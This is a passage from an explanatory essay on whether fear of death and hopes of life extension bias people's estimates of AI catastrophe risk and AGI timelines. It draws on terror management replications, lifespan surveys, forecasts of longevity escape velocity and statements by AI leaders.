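Reading a few paragraphs might also have little effect. Paul had a month to reread the papers, but a respondent has only ten minutes. A longer version of the study could give people reassuring and alarming articles after they read about the cure, and record which ones they open, how long they spend on each and which ones they criticise. If people who hope to live longer criticise the alarming articles and skim the reassuring ones, researchers would see them making the same mistake as Paul.

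## Reminders of death and arguments for accepting it

That experiment would vary what people can hope for. In hundreds of related experiments, psychologists have varied whether people had just been thinking about their own death. If such reminders reliably changed people's judgement, they would help predict how a diagnosis like Ines's might affect her reasoning about AI. The results looked strong for decades but now look much weaker.

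Most of these experiments come from terror management theory, which holds that knowing we will die would cripple us with fear without defences against it. *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* describes two of these defences. People can hope for literal immortality, usually in an afterlife, or for symbolic immortality, by belonging to a culture that will outlast them. Self-esteem also helps, because someone who lives up to their culture's standards can feel they have earned a place in it. The theory therefore predicts that people will defend their worldview more strongly after a reminder of death.

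In the standard experiment, some participants write about "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you" and about what will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The others write about dental pain or something dull like watching television. Everyone then does an unrelated task for a few minutes, because people are supposed to push thoughts of death away at first, and the effect should appear only once those thoughts have returned outside conscious attention (Chew, 2023). Finally, participants might rate one essay that praises their country and another that criticises it.

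### Life extension as a defence against fear

An AI that cured ageing would offer something close to literal immortality without religion. If the theory is right, a reminder of death should make non-believers keener on such an AI, while believers may not need it because they already have religion as a defence against the fear of death.

Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017) report evidence in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* that belief in an afterlife and support for indefinite life extension affect each other. Uri Lifshin, a member of that team, told the news site PsyPost that one of his projects tested whether supporting radical life extension can protect people from anxiety about death. Dolan (2020) reports in *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women* that, in Lifshin's later work, differences in religiosity and attitudes to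 science explained part of the gap between the sexes in support for life extension.

*Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation* reports a more direct experiment with 360 atheists. Some considered an afterlife and others considered medical life extension, and then some in each group thought about death. Thinking about death made the afterlife group defend their secular worldview more strongly, but it had no such effect on the life-extension group. Perhaps the prospect of medical life extension had already calmed them, which would give them a motive to protect their belief in it from criticism.

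Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied attitudes to mind uploading, which means copying a person's brain and mind to a computer. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, examines the influence of disgust, ideas of purity and familiarity with science fiction. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later survey of 1,007 people, cites earlier findings that people who fear death more tend to approve of uploading more. In the new survey, people who believed in an afterlife or felt that their existence mattered approved less.

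Older people also condemned uploading more than younger people did, according to a passage from the first paper quoted in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a LessWrong post. This doesn't fit well with the idea that having little time left makes people keen on any technology that might save them. Laakasuo's team suggest that younger people are more accepting because they grew up with such ideas in books and films. These findings are all correlations about moral approval, so they don't show whether people who fear death also underestimate the dangers of a technology.

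### Do death reminders make people take risks?

Reminding healthy students of death by having them write about dying doesn't change how many years they have to lose. If it made them more willing to gamble, the dead-anyway effect couldn't explain why.

Some early studies did find that reminders of death increased risk-taking. Bakadesuyo's *Should you think about death before you go to a casino?* reprints the abstract of one in which people reminded of death made riskier choices and did worse in a laboratory gambling game. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* lists others in which reminders increased risky driving, gambling and sunbathing among people whose self-esteem depended on those activities. Its own experiment, however, found that thinking about death made people more patient. A preregistered replication, described earlier, found no such change.

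In a small American study from 2011, students who had grown up poor took more financial risks after reading about rising violence, while those who had grown up wealthier took fewer. Pepper (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, failed to reproduce this in three experiments with 393 British participants in total. The reminder had no significant effect on risk-taking in any of them, and the direction of the difference changed from one to the next. In the third, participants who felt that the world was unsafe after reading the article took fewer risks.

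A larger American replication, with more than 1,000 adults, did find the predicted difference between people from poorer and wealthier backgrounds, but it amounted to less than one extra risky choice out of seven (Dolan, 2025, *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*). These gambles were over money, usually hypothetical, so they are very weak evidence about whether a frightened person would gamble with their life.

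### Twenty-one laboratories and no effect

The most important test of the theory's main prediction is *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, in which 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment. In the original experiment, Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay. The project was meant to test whether expert help makes replications more successful, so about half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with some of the original researchers, while the others had to design their own from the published article.

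It couldn't test that, because neither group reproduced the effect. Across more than 2,000 participants, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski replied that the team hadn't followed its plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. At least one of the original authors had also said they wouldn't run the study at that time, in the months around Donald Trump's first election.

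In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues analysed the data under 45 rules for which participants and laboratories to include. All but two analyses favoured no effect, and those two favoured an effect only by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times as likely if the reminders had no effect as if they had the same positive effect in every laboratory. With Chatard's selections, the evidence was too weak to support either conclusion, because the strictest kept only 225 people.

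Another possibility is that the writing task barely makes people think about death. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Participants completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". People who had written about death averaged only 0.17 more death-related words than people who had written about dental pain. They also produced more of these words immediately than after a delay, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

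So the task works, but weakly. Rife and colleagues point out that the theory could therefore still be right, since a stronger reminder might make people defend their worldviews. But if the usual task is too weak to produce the effect, the hundreds of successful experiments that used something like it become hard to explain.

### What the published successes are worth

Chew describes an older review in which 221 of 277 experiments supported the theory. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and advise future researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. Past experiments averaged around 28 people per group, which is enough to detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. The older review's success rate of about 80% is therefore suspiciously high. Many failures must have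 gone unpublished, or researchers must have tried several analyses until one worked.

Chen and colleagues tried different corrections for this bias and got conflicting results. They conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects but that many individual findings may be spurious. The correlation they suggest is equivalent to about 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the upper limit of the Many Labs 4 interval, so it seems too high, at least for that experiment.

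Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile blog post about the same data, argues that the corrected results can't rule out that all the significant findings are false positives, except for 15 that are too strong to be due to chance. It adds that errors or fraud could have produced those 15. This conclusion is harsher than the review's, but the practical difference is small because neither analysis gives a reliable way to identify the real effects.

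An earlier review, *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern. It combined 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm they have just been thinking about. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations before correction and between −0.36 and 0.15 afterwards. Smaller replications have also failed, including those in *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) and two experiments with 101 and 784 people in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*.

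Terror management theory therefore can't support much of an argument about AI. Even the experiment with atheists needs replicating before anyone relies on it, because its groups had about 90 participants each and Chen and colleagues suggest 200. People may still fear death and take comfort in religion, their country or technology. The failed replications show only that a few minutes of writing about death does little. A real diagnosis lasts for months and changes a person's plans, and it could easily affect their judgement in ways that no writing task can reproduce.

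### Persuading oneself that death is good

Someone who expects to die can also find comfort by deciding that they didn't want more life anyway. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns for research to reverse ageing, calls this the "pro-aging trance". He argues that it made sense to put ageing out of mind, or to find reasons to call it a blessing, while nobody could do anything about it. The problem is that people keep giving those reasons once researchers might be able to do something. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a wry remark that if old people stayed healthy, we could no longer comfort a widow by saying that death had delivered her husband from suffering.

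The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the general problem as one of adaptive preferences, using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Like wishful thinking, an adaptive preference can bring relief, but it does so by changing what a person wants rather than what they expect.

It can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose Ines, before her diagnosis, tells herself that life after 85 isn't worth having. Since she is 70, this belief reduces the value of a success from 20 years to 15 and her break-even risk from 30% to about 7%. She estimates the probability of catastrophe at 20%, so she now refuses a bet she would have accepted before. By her earlier values, she has given up two expected years, the same amount Paul lost by accepting a bet he should have refused.

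But that is a loss only if the earlier values were the right ones. Perhaps she has thought properly about old age for the first time.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Bostrom and Ord used the test to examine objections to enhancing human intelligence, but it also applies to lifespan.

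If someone thinks it would be bad if people typically lived to 150, but doesn't think it would be better than now if they died at 60, he seems to think that the best lifespan is somewhere near the present American average of 79. That average is the result of evolution, medicine and public health. Nobody chose it as the ideal length for a human life, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were ideal.

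He might reply that people have built their careers, pensions and families around lives of about 80 years, so a large change in either direction would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for this reply, the double reversal test. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors give everyone a lasting treatment that exactly offsets the loss. Later the pollution clears, so people will live to about 100 unless someone reverses the treatment. If he wouldn't reverse it, he must think the extra 20 years are worth the disruption.

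He could still have good reasons to stop well short of 150. LessWrong's *Reversal test* stresses that people can often meet the challenge, and that the test doesn't show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified.

### How long people want to live

Many people don't think the present lifespan is ideal. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* reports that 29% of 8,750 adults surveyed in September 2025 wanted to reach 100. The average desired age of 91 is well above American life expectancy, though most people have seen somebody reach it. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 internet survey in Japan that found an average desired lifespan of 77.1 years, which is below life expectancy there. Respondents who wanted shorter lives tended to be more anxious about old age, illness, money or loneliness.

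How people answer questions about living much longer depends heavily on what they are promised. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on a Pew survey about a treatment that would let people live to 120, and Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* describes a survey of about 900 Americans. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked about lifespan with and without a guarantee of good health. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity treatments, gives the percentages they found.

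| Survey | What people considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Medical Xpress | A treatment to live to 120 | 56% would refuse it |
| Futurism | A pill to live forever at one's current age | 33% would take it, 42% would refuse, 25% were unsure |
| Donner and colleagues | Lifespan, with no guarantee of health | 65% preferred to stop at 85 |
| Donner and colleagues | Lifespan, with physical and mental health guaranteed | 80% wanted to live past 120 |

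The last two rows suggest that most people who turn down a longer life do so because they expect to spend the extra years in old age. They may have pictured thirty more years of frailty, which it is sensible to refuse. The bet on superintelligence offers rejuvenation, so the guaranteed version better indicates how attractive success would be. It leaves out the risk of killing everyone, so it can't show how many people would take the bet.

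Some of the remaining reluctance concerns other people. In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, 51% thought that living to 120 would be bad for society, and 66% expected only the wealthy to get the treatments. Someone who refuses for these reasons might still want the extra years very much.

The same survey found that two thirds of people thought most others would want the treatment, although most said they would refuse it themselves. They may have misjudged other people. Wanting to live to 120 may also sound greedy, so that people admit to it less often than they feel it. The LessWrong Statement suggests something similar about the bet itself.

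People are less modest, on average, about how long strangers should live. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey of 198 Britons in which 69% preferred a future population of 2 million living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. This preference for longer lives over more lives weakened only at around 150 years. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people don't generally regard 80 years as the proper length of a life.

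### Accepting death without deceiving oneself

One in five people in Donner's survey didn't want to live past 120, even if guaranteed good health. The survey gives no reason to think that they are the most deeply entranced, as de Grey might say. A person can value a life with a definite shape, or want to make room for others, and hold that view calmly for decades. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become tedious for anyone who remained recognisably the same person. His argument doesn't count against living to 150, and many philosophers reject it, but it deserves an answer, and calling it a trance doesn't answer it.

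It also seems unlikely that people accept death mainly because they are running out of time. *To Live or Die* describes a study of 715 university students in four European countries, of whom only about a quarter wanted to live to 100 or beyond. This doesn't rule out adaptive preferences, because students, like older people, have grown up knowing that ageing is unavoidable.

Elster distinguished preferences that shift without a person noticing from those a person deliberately cultivates, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The woman with lung cancer who refused chemotherapy because she had lived a full life could have come to her preference either way. We can't tell which from her refusal alone, and the "full cup" view of a complete life would justify the refusal in both cases.

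Wanting a very long life isn't evidence of bias either. If four in five people want one when guaranteed good health, the wish is far too common to show whose estimates are wrong. It gives them a motive for wishful thinking, as fear of extinction does for healthy people.

Accepting death can also distort beliefs. Suppose Ines decides that 85 years are enough, and in the same week her estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 20% to 40%, though she has read nothing new about AI. She would be making Paul's mistake in the opposite direction.

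## Whether forecasters date AI within their own lifetimes

Paul's fear of dying changed how dangerous he thought AI was. It could also have changed when he expected AI to arrive, since a cure that comes after his death is no use to him. Dates are easier to check for this bias than probabilities of catastrophe, because many forecasters publish their predicted dates and anyone can look up the forecasters' ages.

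### A talk in Linz

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks heard it and described it in his book *Flesh and Machines*; Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their consciousness into computers. She plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched in every case.

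Nobody can check Maes's finding, because she neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) lists a piece by her on building artificial creatures but omits the talk. Brooks was there, so the omission is no reason to doubt that she gave it, but his summary leaves out how many people she found and how close the matches were.

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned the story into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope among people awaiting the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unrecognisable. The Maes–Garreau point is the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. The Maes–Garreau law is that most favourable predictions about future technology are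 dated no later than that point.

Kelly also gathered all the singularity predictions he could find. Only half of them, rather than "most", placed the singularity before the forecaster's death, and that assumes the forecaster lived to 100, which few people do.

He also had an innocent explanation for the pattern. People find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they expect whatever they can picture to happen before they die. If that is right, people should predict earlier dates for both disasters and cures, whereas wishful thinking should lead them to predict earlier dates only for cures.

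### Just in time, or just in my lifetime

Maes reported that people expect the technology just in time, at the end of their lives, whereas Kelly's law requires only that they expect it at some point before they die. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 15 years fits Kelly's law but not Maes's finding.

If people date AI to the end of their lives, the predicted date should usually be close to the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this with a database of predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of these, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. They don't estimate how many would do so by chance, but if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected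 death, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year range.

Maes's pattern also implies that older forecasters should expect AI sooner, by nearly a year for each extra year of age. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI in a version of the same dataset.

These results rule out a strong effect but not a weak one. Suppose a fifth of forecasters predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, and the rest ignored their age. If the standard deviation was 14 years for ages and 30 years for the other forecasts, the correlation between age and forecast would be about −0.1, and 55 predictions are too few to distinguish that from zero. The predictions probably come from fewer than 55 people, because the database includes several forecasters more than once.

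Armstrong and Sotala's paper contains a mistake, which Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had found that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but the spreadsheet column they used to separate the two groups recorded how each person had arrived at a date. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant relying on an expert's unexplained judgement, so an expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert, and a few people, including Brooks, counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. It invalidates their comparison of experts with non-experts but doesn't affect the lifespan test, which pools everyone and doesn't use that column.

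Counting the predictions that fall within forecasters' lifetimes isn't enough to test Kelly's law, because young forecasters have so many years left that most unbiased predictions would fall within their lifetimes too. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Any American under 55 who picks a date in that range has put AI within their expected lifetime, and someone in their early sixties has put it near the end of theirs, whether or not they are afraid of dying.

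Public predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts found, in what it calls a rough comparison, that median dates are about a decade later in surveys than in voluntary public statements. People who expect AI soon may have more reason to talk about it. That would put more of the published dates within forecasters' lifetimes even without wishful thinking.

A better test would compare people who need an early date to live to see AI with people who don't. If the honest forecast is 30 years, a 35-year-old has no need to change it, but Paul, who has 14 years left, would have to cut it by more than half. In a dataset with few old forecasters, such cuts would hardly change the correlation between forecasts and age, but they should leave too few predictions just after people's expected deaths and too many just before, because forecasters who would narrowly miss AI would choose earlier dates. Armstrong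 and Sotala's test can't detect this shift because it counts the five years before and after expected death together, so a forecast moved from three years after death to three years before would stay in the same count.

Even if people do forecast earlier dates for AI because they want to live to see it, this may not make them more reckless. A person is much more likely to die during a year's delay at 80 than at 60, so a selfish 55-year-old who wishfully expects the launch in 5 years rather than 25 has less reason to hurry it.

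### Forecasts of longevity escape velocity

Armstrong and Sotala tested dates for human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that if fear of death causes the bias, it should be much stronger in forecasts of things that might save people fairly directly, such as mind uploading. Maes had collected forecasts of uploading, so she could have been right about those even though the pattern doesn't appear in forecasts of AI.

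How much this matters depends on how soon the forecaster expects life extension to follow AI. Maes's colleagues, as Kelly describes them, thought a superhuman AI could develop mind uploading immediately, so an early date for AI was also an early date for immortality. Someone who expects decades of medical research after AI arrives could give an honest date for AI and still be wishful about how long the research will take.

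Today's nearest equivalent is longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year per year. Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist who complained of a "pro-aging trance", coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). As Steele (2026) explains in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, medicine only needs to cure whatever would kill a person next, not everything at once. A child of the 1950s might have escaped polio through a new vaccine, then a heart attack through statins, and then lived long enough to receive a new cancer treatment.

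If the gains are steady, someone with *L* years left who gets back a fraction *g* of each year will live *L*/(1 − *g*) more years. Steele puts the recent gain at a couple of months a year, which would turn the 14 years Ines had before her diagnosis into about 17. *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of updates on the futurist's forecasts, reproduces his claim that diligent people can already get back as much as four months a year, which would give her 21 years. As *g* approaches 1, the number of years grows without limit.

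Kurzweil is 78 and expects longevity escape velocity around 2032. Gefen (2026) reports in the Ynetnews article *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists are "far from convinced". The encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity* says that de Grey forecasts a 50% chance of reaching it by 2036. It also says that in 2018 Kurzweil expected it in 10 to 12 years, so his date has since slipped by two to four years. The futurist Peter Diamandis expects it in 2030. The table compares their dates with the approximate remaining life expectancy of American men of the same ages.

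| Forecaster | Age | Escape velocity | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 78 | Around 2032 | 10 |
| Diamandis | 65 | 2030 | 18 |
| de Grey | 63 | 50% chance by 2036 | 20 |

All three dates fall within the forecaster's expected lifetime, as Kelly's law predicts, but only Kurzweil's is within five years of its end. This doesn't show why the forecasters chose those dates. Three famous optimists are also a very poor sample, because people rarely become famous for predicting escape velocity as late as 2150.

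Younger people make similar forecasts. Steele quotes Demis Hassabis, the 50-year-old head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the end of disease could come "within the next decade or so". Dario Amodei, the 43-year-old head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Both could live to see these advances even if they came later. But both run AI companies, so they aren't a neutral comparison.

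Larger groups are less hopeful. In Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), a forecasting question that is still open, 142 people gave a combined estimate of May 2054 for the first country to do so. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 92% chance that superintelligence would come first, and a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. Many of them therefore seem to see AI as the way to a longer life.

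The forecasters' dates are not very consistent. The site's estimate for when lifespans will increase by more than 0.75 years per year was June 2062, eight years later than its estimate for a faster rate of progress. Differences in definitions or forecasters may explain this, but the estimates are clearly imprecise enough that wishful thinking could shift them.

Experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expect far less. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. Life expectancy was 79 in 2023, so the forecast for rapid progress amounts to a gain of about two and a half months a year. If the United States reached escape velocity in 2054 and sustained it, life expectancy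 would rise by at least 46 years by 2100. Neither Metaculus nor the institute breaks these forecasts down by age, which a test of the law would require.

### When AI is only a few years away

Forecast dates for AI itself have moved much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Changes in researchers' life expectancies can't explain a 13-year shift between surveys a year apart.

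Some groups expect AI sooner still. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* gives a median date for AGI of 2035 among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and 2030 on LessWrong. With dates this early, nearly everyone's forecast fits Kelly's law, so the fit no longer reveals anything about the forecaster. Even an 80-year-old American can expect to live until about 2035, and so has no need to adjust a forecast of 2030 to fall within their lifetime. The test for Maes's pattern also misleads, because an 80-year-old who repeats the usual forecast will appear to have dated AI to their own death.

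The old tests still have some power to detect motivated reasoning among more cautious forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. Someone over about 60 who shares that view has a motive to predict an earlier date.

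If wishful thinking shifted forecasts by a few years, the shift would be hard to detect, because small changes in a question's wording can move the answers by decades. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that the researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also provide rare data on age, from a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedish adults. Respondents who believed that AI would bring about a development estimated when by choosing one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. Older people expected major medical breakthroughs slightly sooner, but the correlation was −0.07 and not statistically significant. They also expected superintelligent machines beyond human control sooner, with a significant correlation of −0.19. If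 a wish to live were biasing their estimates, the medical correlation should have been the stronger one.

The result fits Kelly's innocent explanation better, since people who can't picture the world after their death would also predict earlier dates for disasters. Knowledge may explain part of the result, because older respondents rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people who did so tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner. But controlling for self-rated knowledge reduces the correlation only to about −0.15. Swedish men and women gave similar dates, although Maes had suspected that it was mainly men who hoped to escape death through technology.

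Age had no significant overall effect on which group survey respondents belonged to, but one pattern does look like wishful thinking. Compared with younger people, older people were more likely to belong to a group that expected medical breakthroughs and mostly dismissed uncontrollable superintelligence than to a group that expected both.

The medical question was also a weak test of wishful thinking. About 57% of respondents expected major breakthroughs within ten years, soon enough for most 70-year-olds to live to see them, so even older respondents had little reason to shift their forecasts earlier. A question about a cure for ageing would have been a much stronger test, but the survey didn't include one.

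## How to tell a considered gamble from a biased one

Ages and dates can reveal a pattern across many forecasters, but they can't show whether one person has judged the bet honestly. People's own accounts of their reasons might help. Some people in AI have talked about death, though the most damning statements are secondhand.

### What people in AI have said about dying

Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people who want to press ahead with AI quietly admit to doing it for their own immortality, and would risk every life on the planet for even a small chance of it. They call this "mustache-twirling villainy" and do not name anyone. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) reports often hearing a less openly selfish argument, that AI might cause mass deaths, but ageing has a 100% chance of killing us without major progress in AI.

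Tristan Harris, a technology critic, gives a less direct account. In an interview transcript from The Singju Post, he quotes a friend who had questioned people at the top of the AI companies and concluded that "they feel they'll die either way". Harris had also heard that a co-founder of one of those companies, considering a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, said, "I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Harris's host had heard almost the same story from a friend, but both stories could come from the same conversation.

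If the story is true, the co-founder wasn't obviously underestimating the danger, since 20% is a high risk to admit to. The weak point is the co-founder's assumption that everyone who survives gets utopia. For the selfish person with 40 years left and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk is 7% if survival brings a one-in-ten chance of the long life, and 44% if survival guarantees it.

Public statements are milder. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model, Elon Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Someone who only wants to witness superintelligence has little reason to play down the danger, since they could get their wish even if it went badly. Sam Altman doesn't want to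 live forever, according to Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time*, but he could still want to live to 200.

Dario Amodei's father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment had turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said "my father died because of cures that could have happened a few years ..." while rejecting the charge that he wants to slow AI down. When the same interviewer asked whether his career had been a quest to spare other people such a loss, he said, "I think that's a piece of it", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He was talking about other people's lives and didn't mention hoping to extend his own.

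The interviewer then asked whether his desire for impact might lead him to discount the possibility that nobody can control AI. Amodei answered that he had warned about the dangers more than anyone else in the industry and saw "absolutely no evidence" that control was impossible. His warnings show that he will say things other executives dislike, but neither they nor an admission that grief drove him would establish whether he is right about control.

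### Fear of death has competition

The LessWrong post *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* attributes the rush towards superintelligence to terror of death, though Wood himself adds profit, geopolitics and personal prestige. Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, but thinks glory and ambition probably drive him more than money does, and doesn't mention fear of death. He bases this partly on the heroic tone of an essay's last paragraph, which is weak evidence of motive.

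These motives should lead to different choices. Suppose a 60-year-old developer can launch now with a 20% chance of catastrophe, or let a rival launch next year with a 10% chance. A developer who only wants the long life should let the rival launch, because that raises their chance of getting it from 80% to 89%, after counting the risk of dying during the year. One who wants glory or profit may prefer to launch first. Developers who say they are racing to save lives could make that claim more believable by saying when they would step aside.

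### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) argues that delaying AI by ten years wouldn't be worth a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk, because nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. Barnett has a stake in fast progress because he co-founded a company that aims to automate the whole economy, but anyone can check his calculation without knowing that.

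Barnett's sum is a bit off. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years from all causes, though an ageing population will raise that somewhat. His conclusion still holds if only living people count. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million of them, so a ten-year delay that achieved this would lose more lives than it saved if faster AI would have prevented at least one in seven of those 620 million deaths. Whether faster AI would prevent that many is a much better thing to argue about than Barnett's company.

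Motive matters more when someone offers an estimate and asks others to trust it. Häggström complains that Amodei does this by writing, in an essay on AI risk, that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about predicting AI from simple arguments. Experience in a laboratory may well be real evidence, but outsiders can't inspect it, and the people who have it usually have careers at stake too. Häggström says Amodei should set out what he learned and why it makes disaster less likely. This is surely right, because readers could then judge the reasoning for themselves.

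Until someone does that, readers have to decide how far to discount the estimate. Suppose you think an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A neutral expert judges such systems correctly 80% of the time. A hopeful expert calls a safe system safe 95% of the time, but also calls a dangerous one safe 70% of the time. A campaigner is equally biased toward calling systems dangerous. The table uses these invented figures to show what you should believe after hearing from each person.

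| Who gives the opinion | Chance of danger if they call it safe | Chance of danger if they call it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 20% | 80% |
| Hopeful expert | 42% | 86% |
| Campaigner | 14% | 58% |

The hopeful expert's reassurance is still evidence of safety, though weak. People who learn that someone has a motive often mistakenly treat that person's opinion as evidence for the opposite. A warning from the same expert deserves more weight than a neutral expert's warning, because it goes against what the expert wants to believe.

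The same discount applies to people who warn of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Zhao (2025) that at 77 he saw his mission as warning people about AI rather than doing more research. Someone with that mission would find it awkward to decide that the danger was small. But a selfish person of 77 has more to gain from an early launch than most, so Hinton is arguing against one of his interests even if he has another in being proved right. Yudkowsky and Soares have books and reputations that depend on the danger, but they also write that they dream of the wonderful futures superintelligence could bring. Adding up a person's motives rarely gives a clear answer, so checking how they reached their estimate is usually more productive.

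### Take life extension off the table

Paul could borrow from the proposed survey experiment and imagine that the system's cure for ageing works only before birth. He should then accept less risk, but his estimate of the probability of catastrophe should stay at 20%. If it rises to something like 35%, the hope of a cure was probably lowering his original estimate.

He has to imagine an equally capable system, because a less capable one might give him a legitimate reason to lower his estimate. A more basic problem is that he can see what the test is for and repeat his estimate of 20%.

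News about ageing would be harder to prepare for. Wood is the part-time executive director of a charity that is testing eight treatments together on middle-aged mice, after an earlier trial of four fell short. The charity aims to at least double the year or so that such mice have left. Wood predicts that credible progress of this kind would make people less willing to tolerate risks from AI. He offers no data for this, and he has a stake in the prediction because he asks readers for donations, but it is worth testing.

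Suppose the mice do well and Ines, who has not yet been diagnosed, now expects 17 more years from ordinary medicine instead of 14. If a successful launch is still worth 20 years to her, her break-even risk falls from 30% to 15%. She estimates the risk at 20%, so she should now refuse the bet, but her estimate shouldn't change. If thousands of people raised their catastrophe estimates after good news about mice, that would be strong evidence that wishful thinking had been lowering them.

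### Write the estimate down first

Paul should record his estimate, with his reasons, before he works out his break-even risk. Once he knows he can accept 30%, an estimate of 28% becomes convenient. If he had written down his original 40%, he would have to say what he had learned in the following month that lowered his estimate. He could then see that all of it came from hunting for mistakes in papers he disliked.

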